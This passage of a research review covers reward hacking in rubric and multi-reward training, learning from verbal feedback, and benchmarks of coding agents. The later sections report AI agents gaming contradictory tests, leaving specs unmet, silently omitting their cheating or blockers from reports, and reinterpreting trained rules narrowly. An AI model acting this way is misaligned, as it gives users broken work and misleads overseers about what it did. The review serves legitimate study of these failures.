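### When easy criteria make up for a hard one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the reward hacking to combining criteria in a weighted sum. The study trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each case, which is what published work usually reports. Appropriateness is the score on separate, physician-agreed criteria for whether the answer gets the decision right for the user. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 2025 gains on HealthBench were measured on case-specific criteria, so they don't establish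 that the answers became more appropriate.

The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the reply should not bury the advice to see a doctor.

The problem was visible before any training. When the experimenters edited the untrained model's answers and recalculated the reward, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A mention of fluids may earn as much as a correct decision about urgent care, and is far easier for the model to produce.

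The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, suppose one group contains the urgent care and aspirin criteria, with a combined weight of 1.9, and the other contains the rest, with a combined weight of 1.3. Answer A still earns 0.59, but answer B now earns 1.3 / 3.2, or 0.41. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

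| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers had almost no effect, which suggests that length was not the main cause. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. A single overall rating did as well as ProRubric, so the benefit may come more from no longer rewarding each criterion separately than from requiring every criterion to hold.

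All these versions still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the original ones, because a model can gain by satisfying additional groups. The study therefore complements Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation more than it refutes it. The weighted sum accounts for part of the damage, and gaps in the criteria may account for much of the rest. Penalising the model for departing from its original behaviour is a crude way to protect whatever the rubric omits, and it restored appropriateness only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

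Training the model to imitate example answers from the same collection did better in this setting. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and improved coverage, although accuracy fell on multiple-choice tests of medicine and science.

The damage also varied by field. In one comparison, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which sets the whole reward to zero if an answer clearly fails any essential criterion, so Answer B would earn nothing. Such rules work only if the list contains the right criteria. *LIFT* (2026) describes a model that earned a reward of 1 if it met every constraint in a prompt and 1/256 otherwise. The constraints covered things like formatting, but nothing checked whether the answer addressed the question. The median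 answer shrank from 114 words to 18, and on a prompt about nested quotations, the model earned the full reward for a jumble of quotation marks and fragments of algebra.

### Random omissions and deliberate attacks

A model can exploit a fixed rubric with a habit that works on every prompt, such as opening with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised". Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make such habits less reliable by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step. The remaining criteria are the same for all attempts at a prompt, so their scores stay comparable. On average, the method still favours the same answers as the full rubric, but it adds noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

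They trained Qwen models with a weaker judge and tracked quality with a stronger one on different sets of questions. For the model with 8 billion parameters, ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on difficult HealthBench questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on ResearchQA, a test of answers to scholarly questions. On HealthBench, ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between attempts also did slightly worse, perhaps because the model was learning to exploit those criteria.

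Dropping similar criteria together helped further. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each independently with a 50% chance removes all three only one time in eight, while dropping them as a block with the same chance removes all three half the time.

Dropout mostly slows the decline. On ResearchQA, the model trained without it peaked at 67.5 before falling, so stopping at the peak would have been better than continuing with dropout. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training reward keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to estimate the stopping point without a stronger judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write them without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

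Omitting criteria at random cannot add one that nobody wrote. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria before training begins. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another confirms that the defect is real. A third revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves it. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

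The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. The average number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists. In training, the repaired rubrics produced the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. This is promising but indirect evidence on reward hacking, since the experiments didn't track the models' decline over long training runs. The method also applies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep revising the reward only once, and it can find only the defects that its own models can detect.

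### Keeping the scores apart

The same problem arises when developers combine a few simple scores. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it with the sum of its scores for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Within five training steps, the total score rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, and correct ones then became too rare to learn from.

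In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain why adding scores together can lead to reward hacking even if every score is accurate. Suppose a model can either try to solve a problem, which succeeds 90% of the time, or write a brief guess, which is never correct. If correctness and brevity are each worth 1 and no answer can earn both, trying scores 0.9 on average and guessing scores 1. They prove that, in a simplified version of training, the model ends up always guessing, even if it starts out mostly trying. In their experiments, reducing the weight on brevity delayed this collapse, but a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

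Developers commonly compare attempts by adding up each attempt's scores, subtracting the average total and dividing by the spread, which can erase differences. If one of two attempts meets no criteria and the other meets one, the results are −1 and +1, and they are the same if the other meets two. *GDPO* (2026) instead standardises each criterion's scores before adding them, which gives −2 and +2 in the second case, and reports better results on tasks where models use tools. *MO-GRPO* (2025) uses a similar method to stop the score that varies most from dominating, and reports that it avoided reward hacking in translation and instruction following. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, standardising the scores did not prevent the collapse, because brevity still counted as much as correctness.

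Another approach sets targets. The model maximises one score while keeping the others above chosen levels. In the version described by *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), each target has a weight, which starts at zero and changes after every step:

new weight = old weight + rate × (target − current average), or 0 if that is negative

If 80% of answers should be brief but only 50% are, and the update rate is 0.1, the weight on brevity rises by 0.03. Once more than 80% are brief, the weight falls, so extra brevity gradually stops increasing the reward. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that if developers combine the scores before standardising them, changing one weight also alters the influence of the others.

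Constraints can also limit how far training optimizes an unreliable score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method, based on 2023 work by Moskovitz and others, that finds the point where a score stops tracking a more trusted measure and trains the model only up to that point. This requires a trusted measure. A target for brevity does not ensure that the brief answers are correct, and the constrained methods that Li and colleagues tested also lost accuracy.

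Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training, giving more weight to scores that are low, unstable or no longer improving. Average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with adjusted weights. Compliance with the format and length rules was about 70% with adjusted weights, compared with 94% with fixed weights.

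Li and colleagues propose rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct, so a short wrong answer earns nothing. With this rule, a Qwen model solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the scores were simply added. Its answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. To choose which score comes first, the method trains briefly on each one and picks the score that changes the model least, on the theory that easily exploited scores cause large shifts. It picked correctness in every test, but those tests were in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. In medical advice, even the most important criterion depends on a verifier's judgement, and putting that criterion first increases the harm done by the verifier's mistakes about it.

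## Whether descriptions and feedback in words change what agents learn

With a rubric, the agent learns from a score based on written criteria. Designers can also give the agent the words themselves, either as instructions it reads while acting or as comments on what it has done. If rewards lose some of the detail in what the designer means, words should affect which goal an agent acquires and not only how fast it learns.

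To check which of two goals an agent has learned, an experimenter has to put it in situations where the goals require different behavior and score it on both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this by testing their mice in mazes where the cheese was away from the corner. The mice that did badly at reaching the cheese did well at reaching the corner. Most studies of language in training report only how often the agent succeeds at its task, which can improve without any change of goal.

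### When an agent can ignore the words

The main objection to relying on words is that an agent can ignore an instruction that never changes what earns reward in training. Suppose an agent in CoinRun receives an instruction with each level and earns 10 for doing what it says. Compare an agent that obeys with one that ignores the words and always runs to the end wall:

| Training levels | Average reward if it obeys | Average reward if it always runs to the wall |
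|---|---|---|
| Always "fetch the coin", with the coin at the wall | 10 | 10 |
| "Fetch the coin" or "go to the wall", equally often, with the coin at the wall | 10 | 10 |
| The same two instructions, with the coin out of the runner's path | 10 | 5 |

Reading the instruction helps the agent earn the reward only in the third set of levels. Varying the instruction isn't enough unless the rewarded behaviour varies with it. Even then, the agent may learn the wrong meaning. If the coin is always on a high ledge when it isn't at the wall, the agent could learn that "fetch the coin" means "climb". An agent that already understands English has an advantage because it may follow the instruction before any reward has trained it to.

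Starace's thesis defines goal misgeneralization in a way that suits agents of this kind. An agent that has learned to pursue a goal on request misgeneralizes if, in a new setting, it does better at some other goal than at the one it was given:

success at goal 2, when given goal 1 > success at goal 1, when given goal 1

An agent told to "go to the key" that reaches the key in 20% of new rooms but the ball in 70% would meet this definition. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists the thesis's code under BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with instructions in simple English, and the project includes demonstration videos for "turn on the light bulb" and "go to the key". Videos like these can show an agent carrying out an instruction, but not that it got the goal from the words, unless something else in the room would have drawn an agent that ignored them.

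Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied which goal an agent pursues in a simple environment where the designer could specify some goals, but not others, through an explicit input. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment act as unintended instructions. A designer who adds an input for stating the goal therefore can't assume that only this input will affect which goal the agent pursues.

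### Comments on a grid world

In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) added comments to BabyAI that a program generated from templates. Task feedback was a message congratulating the agent on completing part of its mission, such as picking up the right ball. Rule feedback gave the reason an action had failed, such as a closed door in the way.

The agents learned from recordings instead of by trial and error. Each was a Decision Transformer, a network trained to predict the next action in a recording from what came before. The standard version also receives the return earned over the rest of the recording, so a user can later specify a high return to get the matching behaviour. Other versions were given the mission, the comments or some combination. McCallum and colleagues tested the agents on new rooms of familiar kinds and on kinds held out of training.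 For example, an agent might have trained on yellow keys and green boxes but never on a yellow box.

The score was the share of a mission's steps that the agent completed. These are the differences in percentage points, averaged over eight levels, when the agents received no comments during the test:

| What the agent learned from | Compared with | Familiar kinds | Held-out kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
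| Comments only | Mission only | +4.96 | +4.96 |
| Comments only | Return only | +0.05 | +2.33 |
| Mission and all comments | Mission only | +4.28 | +2.41 |
| Mission and rule feedback | Mission only | +5.62 | +2.12 |
| Mission and task feedback | Mission only | −1.34 | −2.15 |
| Return and all comments | Return only | +2.64 | +2.59 |

Individual results vary widely around the averages. On one level where the agent only had to go to a named object, adding task feedback to the mission lowered the score on held-out kinds by 24 points. Giving the comments-only agent its comments during the test usually lowered its score too, perhaps because a trained agent triggers different comments from the ones in the recordings.

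The first row is odd because the comments-only agent beat an agent that was told its mission, even though it received neither the mission nor any comments during the test and so couldn't tell which object to fetch. The return-only agent, which also wasn't given its mission, beat the mission-only agent by about the same margin on familiar kinds. This is probably because a random policy produced all the recordings. It chose its moves without regard to the mission, so the mission would be of little use to a network learning to predict those moves. The comments may have taught the agents something useful about moving around rooms, but the study is poor evidence that words give an agent its goal. It also included no proxy goal that the agents could have pursued instead.

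### A language model as judge

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, did test for the right goal. They used Langosco and colleagues' maze task, with the cheese near the top right corner during training and anywhere during the test. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent trains with the ordinary reward for two thirds of the usual time.
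2. GPT-4 reads records of its runs and looks for ways the training could mislead it. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location could not be told apart.
3. The agent runs through new mazes with the cheese anywhere, without learning from them. GPT-4, which has been told that the goal is the cheese, compares 1,800 pairs of these runs and says which is better.
4. A reward model learns from these judgements, and the agent finishes its training in the original mazes with this model as its reward.

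The reward model gives each run a total score, and training adjusts it so that these scores predict GPT-4's choices:

P(run 1 preferred) = e^(score 1) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2))

Scores of 3 and 1, for example, predict that GPT-4 will prefer the higher-scoring run 88% of the time. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever run came second, so the experimenters showed it every pair in both orders.

They compared this agent with one that kept the ordinary reward, for ten sizes of region. The first agent got more cheese in the test mazes for seven of the sizes and about the same for the other three. The gain was greatest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. With the cheese always there, the reward model never penalised an agent for going to the corner without it, so what the model had learned about cheese made no difference. The same limit applies to an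 instruction the agent can ignore.

GPT-4 found a route in only 10% of mazes, all of which needed three moves or fewer, but in 77% of cases it correctly judged whether a given route reached the goal. A model can therefore be useful as a judge of a task it usually fails.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from words. The judgements were about mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so the reward model gave the agent information from situations that distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. If the designers could have scored those mazes themselves, training the agent in them would have been simpler. Nait El Barj and Sautory have in mind cases where designers can create a new situation but have no reward function for it, or can't change the training environment. In those cases, a model can use a sentence describing the goal to supply the missing scores.

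### Turning a critique into a training signal

Later work has mostly moved from mazes to language models, which can read a critique without having to learn the language first. But users want a good answer at the first attempt, before there is any critique. Developers therefore show the model a critique, let it answer, and then train it to give that answer without the critique.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, published a direct version of this in February 2026. A small Llama model answers a question, a much larger Qwen model criticises the answer, and the small model tries again. Training then makes the second answer more or less likely as a response to the original question alone, in proportion to

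advantage = reward of the second answer − average reward of the first answers

The choice of average affects whether the model learns from the critiques. Suppose two of eight first answers are right, and all eight are right after the critiques. Reinforcement learning would normally subtract the second answers' average reward from each second answer's reward. That gives every second answer an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing from the critiques. Subtracting the first answers' average instead gives each second answer an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

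A second method trains the model to predict the critique as well as to earn reward. This lets the model learn from critiques of failed attempts, which otherwise get only a reward of zero. Song and colleagues compared both methods with GRPO, a standard method that learns from rewards alone. The scores below are for a single answer produced without a critique. They are percentages, except for stories, which a language model graded out of 10.

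| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with a critique and second try | Learning the second answer | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Stories (LitBench) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

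The middle column supports the objection that models can ignore the words. Song and colleagues point out that rewarding both answers would still make sense as an objective if meaningless text replaced the critiques, so it doesn't force the model to learn from them. Models trained this way got better at second answers, but on most tasks their first answers were no better than with ordinary GRPO.

The content of the critiques also mattered. When the experimenters replaced them with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, learning from second answers worked less well. But the critic was about thirty times the size of the model it critiqued, so some of the gain may come from knowledge the larger model passed on in its critiques.

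Another method, SDPO, doesn't need a second answer. As *MulFeRL* (2026) describes it, SDPO runs the first answer through the model again with the feedback included and recalculates each token's probability. It then trains the model to move towards those probabilities when given only the question. Suppose the model wrote "7" at one point, where it gave "7" a probability of 60% and "8" 20%. With a critique pointing out a missed carry, the probabilities become 10% and 70%. Training raises the probability of "8" at that point and leaves alone the tokens that the critique doesn't affect.

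The choice of feedback matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that a critique that followed the model's own reasoning step by step beat feedback from a reference solution by 5.3 points and GRPO by 16.1 points. The critique changed only the tokens where the reasoning failed.

### Training the reader of the critique

In SDPO, nothing trains the model to read critiques well. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, argue that the method stalls for this reason, because the remaining mistakes become subtler while the reader gets no sharper. They train the reader too, which they call the teacher, although it is the same network with the feedback added to its prompt. The teacher implicitly scores each attempt by

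score = β × log (probability with the feedback / probability without it)

where β is a positive constant. If reading the feedback makes a failed attempt half as likely, its score is negative, as it should be. Training raises the scores of successful attempts and lowers those of failed ones, and the ordinary model then learns from the improved teacher.

| Method | Programming, Qwen3-8B | Science, Qwen3-8B | Science, Qwen3-1.7B |
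|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.6 | 73.1 | 69.8 |
| SDPO | 47.3 | 74.4 | 66.3 |
| SDPO with a trained teacher | 49.6 | 77.2 | 74.3 |

The feedback in programming consisted of error messages and failed tests, but on these science questions it was a different, successful attempt at the same question. The gains there therefore don't show whether criticism in words helps, though the model's own critiques worked about as well in a further experiment.

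GRPO still did best on difficult mathematics and with models that had not yet learned to follow instructions and so could make little use of the feedback. SDPO collapsed during training in both cases, and on mathematics a trained teacher only delayed the collapse. Li and colleagues suspect that in mathematics, an imprecise critique keeps the model on a flawed line of reasoning when it should be exploring others.

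Song and colleagues did get gains in mathematics. The studies used different models and critics, but one relevant difference is that Song and colleagues' method checks the second answer against the reward before learning from it, so bad advice that leads to a wrong answer does little harm. The drawback is that the critic can't correct a faulty reward. Suppose a model passes a set of programming tests by printing the expected outputs. The critic flags this, and the model writes a program that tries to solve the problem but fails one test. The second answer has the lower reward, so training discourages it. In SDPO the critic's feedback overrides the reward, so the critic can correct a faulty reward, but its bad advice can do more harm.

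All these studies of language models measured success on the task, and none tested whether the model had learned the intended goal or a proxy. Critiques are especially limited here because they respond to what the model did. If an agent touches a coin at the wall, a critic can't see whether it was after the coin or the wall. Even if the critic said "the coin is what counts", the agent could agree and keep running to the wall.

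### Praise as an instruction

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, train on the feedback without turning it into a reward. They complain that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8. In their method, a model writes answers, a critic comments on them, and the model learns to produce each answer when it sees the question and the comment together. To get a good answer later, the user puts praise in front of the question. By Bayes' rule, the model should then produce

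P(answer | question, comment) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(comment | question, answer)

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and the critic praises 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model learns this relationship perfectly, asking for a praised answer raises its accuracy to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, and asking for a criticised one lowers it to about 3%.

The trained Qwen model responded to the comments. On MATH500, it solved 68.5% of problems after praise and 17.1% after harsh criticism, compared with 63.8% for the untrained model. A comment that mentioned superfluous code led it to include code in 74% of its answers. The accuracy of an ordinary Qwen model hardly changed when it received the same comments as instructions. The method avoids the objection about ignored words because the comments varied with the answers throughout training, and the model needed them to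 predict which answer came next.

After further rounds of training, in which the model generated answers conditioned on praise and learned from new comments on them, it averaged 38.7% on five sets of mathematics problems. GRPO reached 38.4% using numerical scores from the same critic. Luo and colleagues still used correctness to choose their first training answers, one correct and one incorrect for each problem, and used the critic's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

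They also argue that the method avoids reward hacking, because their model matched GRPO's accuracy while getting lower scores from the critic. This is weak evidence, because it suggests that GRPO learned some ways to raise the critic's scores without improving its answers, but not that this reduced its accuracy. Praise also made training unstable when it included remarks about conciseness. The model wrote shorter answers, the critic praised them as concise, and the next round made them shorter still. Training remained unstable until the experimenters removed comments about length.

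## Whether explicit instructions hold when the reward points elsewhere

Developers use critiques and praise to shape a model during training. Afterwards, people mostly steer it with instructions, which may ask for something the training reward did not favour. Programming makes this conflict easy to study. Developers often reward models for code that passes tests, but users want code that does what they described. If a test is wrong, the model can't both pass it and do what the user described.

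Most experiments on conflicts between instructions and reward don't give the model any reward. They give an already trained model a written task and a set of tests, and record which it follows when the two conflict. The tests represent those the model was rewarded for passing in training, so the results are evidence about habits it learned then.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software spread over many files. They had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written task. In the one-off version, the model changed the expected result of a single test so that, for example, a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the conflicting version, it kept the original test and added the altered one beside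 it. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered tests that passed with the known correct repair or with no repair at all.

The prompt told the agent to put the written task first, so the agent could pass every test only by breaking that instruction. The share of tasks passed is therefore the cheating rate, with no need to judge each pass individually, and an honest agent scores 0%.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

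Those figures come from the strictest prompt Zhong and colleagues could devise. They also tried looser prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, but every version told the agent not to modify the tests.

| What else the prompt asked for | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the description and pass all tests | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Follow the description | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Follow the description; if a test is flawed, stop and explain why | 1% | 33% |

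Both models' rates stayed above 85% without "pass all tests" in the prompt, so they weren't simply obeying a badly worded request. Telling them what to do about a bad test did help. The wording made no significant difference to their scores on the original, solvable problems. It also mattered less in realistic software. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

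Agents also cheated less when Zhong and colleagues gave them an honest way to finish by letting them stop and flag the task for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less. Letting agents submit several times and see which tests had failed, as they normally could, raised the average rate from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for all of them, but they then did worse on the original tasks.

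### When the test is the mistake

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) object in *EvilGenie* that many of these passes come from an agent correcting an incorrect test. They call this "arguably desirable behavior", even though it breaks an explicit instruction. A human programmer who found a test that required 5 where the description specified 4 might well fix the test and carry on.

Their own benchmark uses 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of which an agent can solve honestly. Nine have faulty tests, which reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. They tested three companies' coding agents:

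| Agent | Reward hacking, faulty tests | Reward hacking, sound tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5) | 4 of 9 | 1 of 145 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 of 9 | 3 of 145 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2 of 9 | 1 of 145 |

Nine problems are too few for reliable rates, but the gap suggests that ImpossibleBench measures behaviour under an unusual provocation, and that its rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat on ordinary work.

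How far the objection goes depends on what the user is left with. An agent that repairs a faulty test and mentions it leaves a correct program behind. Ozer and Nti (2026) recorded 467 cheating episodes in a later experiment, described in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. In 440 of them, the agent instead left the faulty test as it was, and its own program no longer did what the description required.

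### Saying which comes first

Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a description and five tests, one of which contradicted the description. They told the agent to implement the function as described and not to modify the test file. They also told it that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model did every task under six conditions, which varied the pressure on it and whether the prompt mentioned a human auditor.

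| Model | Episodes with cheating, of 120 | Cheating episodes where the report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

In 97% of the cheating episodes, the model's reasoning identified the conflict between the test and the description, so confusion does not explain most of the cheating. The models' stated principles were also a poor predictor of their behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 had each rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical work dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave them beforehand.

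Ozer and Nti then added two sentences to the prompt, telling the agent to follow the description if a test contradicted it, leave the test failing, and explain the conflict in its report. They called reporting such a conflict "an acceptable outcome", but still told the agent that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. All seven models repeated the 20 tasks with no mention of an auditor, once under no pressure and once after being told of repeated failures, for a total of 280 episodes.

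No agent cheated in the 280 new episodes. In 279 of them, the agent left the bad test failing and reported it. The five models that had cheated before did so in 88% of the matching earlier episodes.

Ozer and Nti did not preregister this part of the study, but a fall from 88% to zero is very unlikely to be an artifact of the analysis. The cause is less clear, because the added text ranks the description above the tests, gives exact instructions, and makes an honest failure acceptable. Any of these might have been enough, though the effect of letting agents flag a task in ImpossibleBench suggests that the last accounts for a good part of the drop.

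The original prompt was also ambiguous because it gave two conditions for success without ranking them. An agent that satisfied the tests had arguably misread its instructions, as agents do with other underspecified requests. But misreading doesn't explain why o3 still disobeyed the strictest ImpossibleBench prompt a third of the time, since that prompt was unambiguous.

The main limit on the remedy is that somebody has to foresee the conflict. Ozer and Nti knew about the bad test because they had put it there. They warn that operators cannot anticipate every such case, so a model's default behaviour still matters.

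### Observers, rules and reports

An instruction can also forbid cheating or mention that someone will look at the work. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) compared these two approaches on the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench. With no added sentence, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 one-off tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 60. None of them passed a conflicting task. Sonnet 5.5 had never cheated in Ozer and Nti's tasks, so the cheating rate evidently depends on the set-up as well as the model.

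Ghosh then gave Sonnet the same 60 one-off tasks with different sentences at the end of its prompt:

| Added sentence | Tasks with cheating, of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| A plain rule against the kind of cheating Sonnet used | 1 |

Sonnet solved 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks under every condition, so the sentences reduced its honest work little or not at all. The rule worked best even though it mentions no observer, which counts against the idea that the model was only avoiding detection. But a rule might still suggest that somebody is checking, and Ghosh says the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

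In a further test, Sonnet had both the sentence about recording and a tool that the prompt falsely described as unrecorded. If the sentence only made Sonnet look for somewhere private to cheat, cheating should have returned. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 with the sentence alone and 24 with neither the sentence nor the tool. It wrote none of the 4 cheats with the tool. The test was large enough to rule out a full return to the original rate, but not a partial one.

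In 52 cheating episodes, Sonnet and Opus never mentioned the cheating unprompted, mostly because they wrote no text for the user at all. When Ghosh then asked for a final report on what the model had changed, why, and "anything they should know", the model said what it had done in all 55 cheating episodes, including three by Haiku. This evidence is limited because Ghosh's wording encouraged confession and all three models come from one company. The agents in Ozer and Nti's study were also supposed to report on their work, but they explained the conflict clearly in only 30% of cheating episodes.

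OpenAI found a related kind of omission in models that may not have been cheating. When it announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it said that in two tests they omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. As with Ghosh's final report, an explicit request recovered information that the user would otherwise have missed. The instructions act when people use the model, though, and don't change whatever in its training caused the omissions.

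### Rules that training has rewarded breaking

Developers don't want to rely on adding the right sentence every time, so they also train models to have a consistent character, with rules that should apply whatever the prompt. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested what happens to such rules when later training rewards breaking them.

Researchers taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, a constitution of five rules, including to be honest, to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. They trained it first on invented documents about the rules, then on example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which a judge rewarded answers that followed the rules. On written tasks whose prompts revealed how the grading could be exploited, the models trained on the constitution gamed the grading less often than the original model. On the SWE-bench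 half of ImpossibleBench, they cheated about as often as the original.

Khursheed and colleagues then trained these models, and the original, in programming environments that rewarded cheating. The original's cheating rate on the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, even when training continued to reward following the constitution. Questions about the constitution's rules made up about a quarter of each training step, and some were about not gaming a metric, but this training in conversation did not carry over to code.

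The rules held better on tasks that the new reward didn't cover. After the same training, the character-trained models still gamed the grading about half as often as the original model on the written tasks, which look nothing like the programming environments.

A second experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests in a particular format. After 60 steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply to the request, compared with 34% for the original model. The character-trained models still remembered the rules but had learned to read them narrowly, which is a risk with any specification that an agent has to interpret.

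It made little difference whether the constitution gave a reason for its rules. The result comes from one small model, and the rewards were deliberately extreme: every programming environment allowed cheating. Ordinary training would reward cheating much less often, so the rules might hold for longer.

### Why permission changes the lesson

If training will reward some bad behaviour anyway, a developer can change what the model learns from it by changing the prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt and leave the request out when people use the model. For example, they trained a model on programs that passed the one visible test without solving the problem, and the training prompt asked for programs of that kind.

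Asking for a fake program in the training prompt removes a conflict between the user's request and the reward. If a user asks for a working program and training rewards a fake one, the model learns to put the reward ahead of the request. When the prompt asks for the fake, following the instruction also earns the reward, so the model can learn to fake programs when asked rather than in general.

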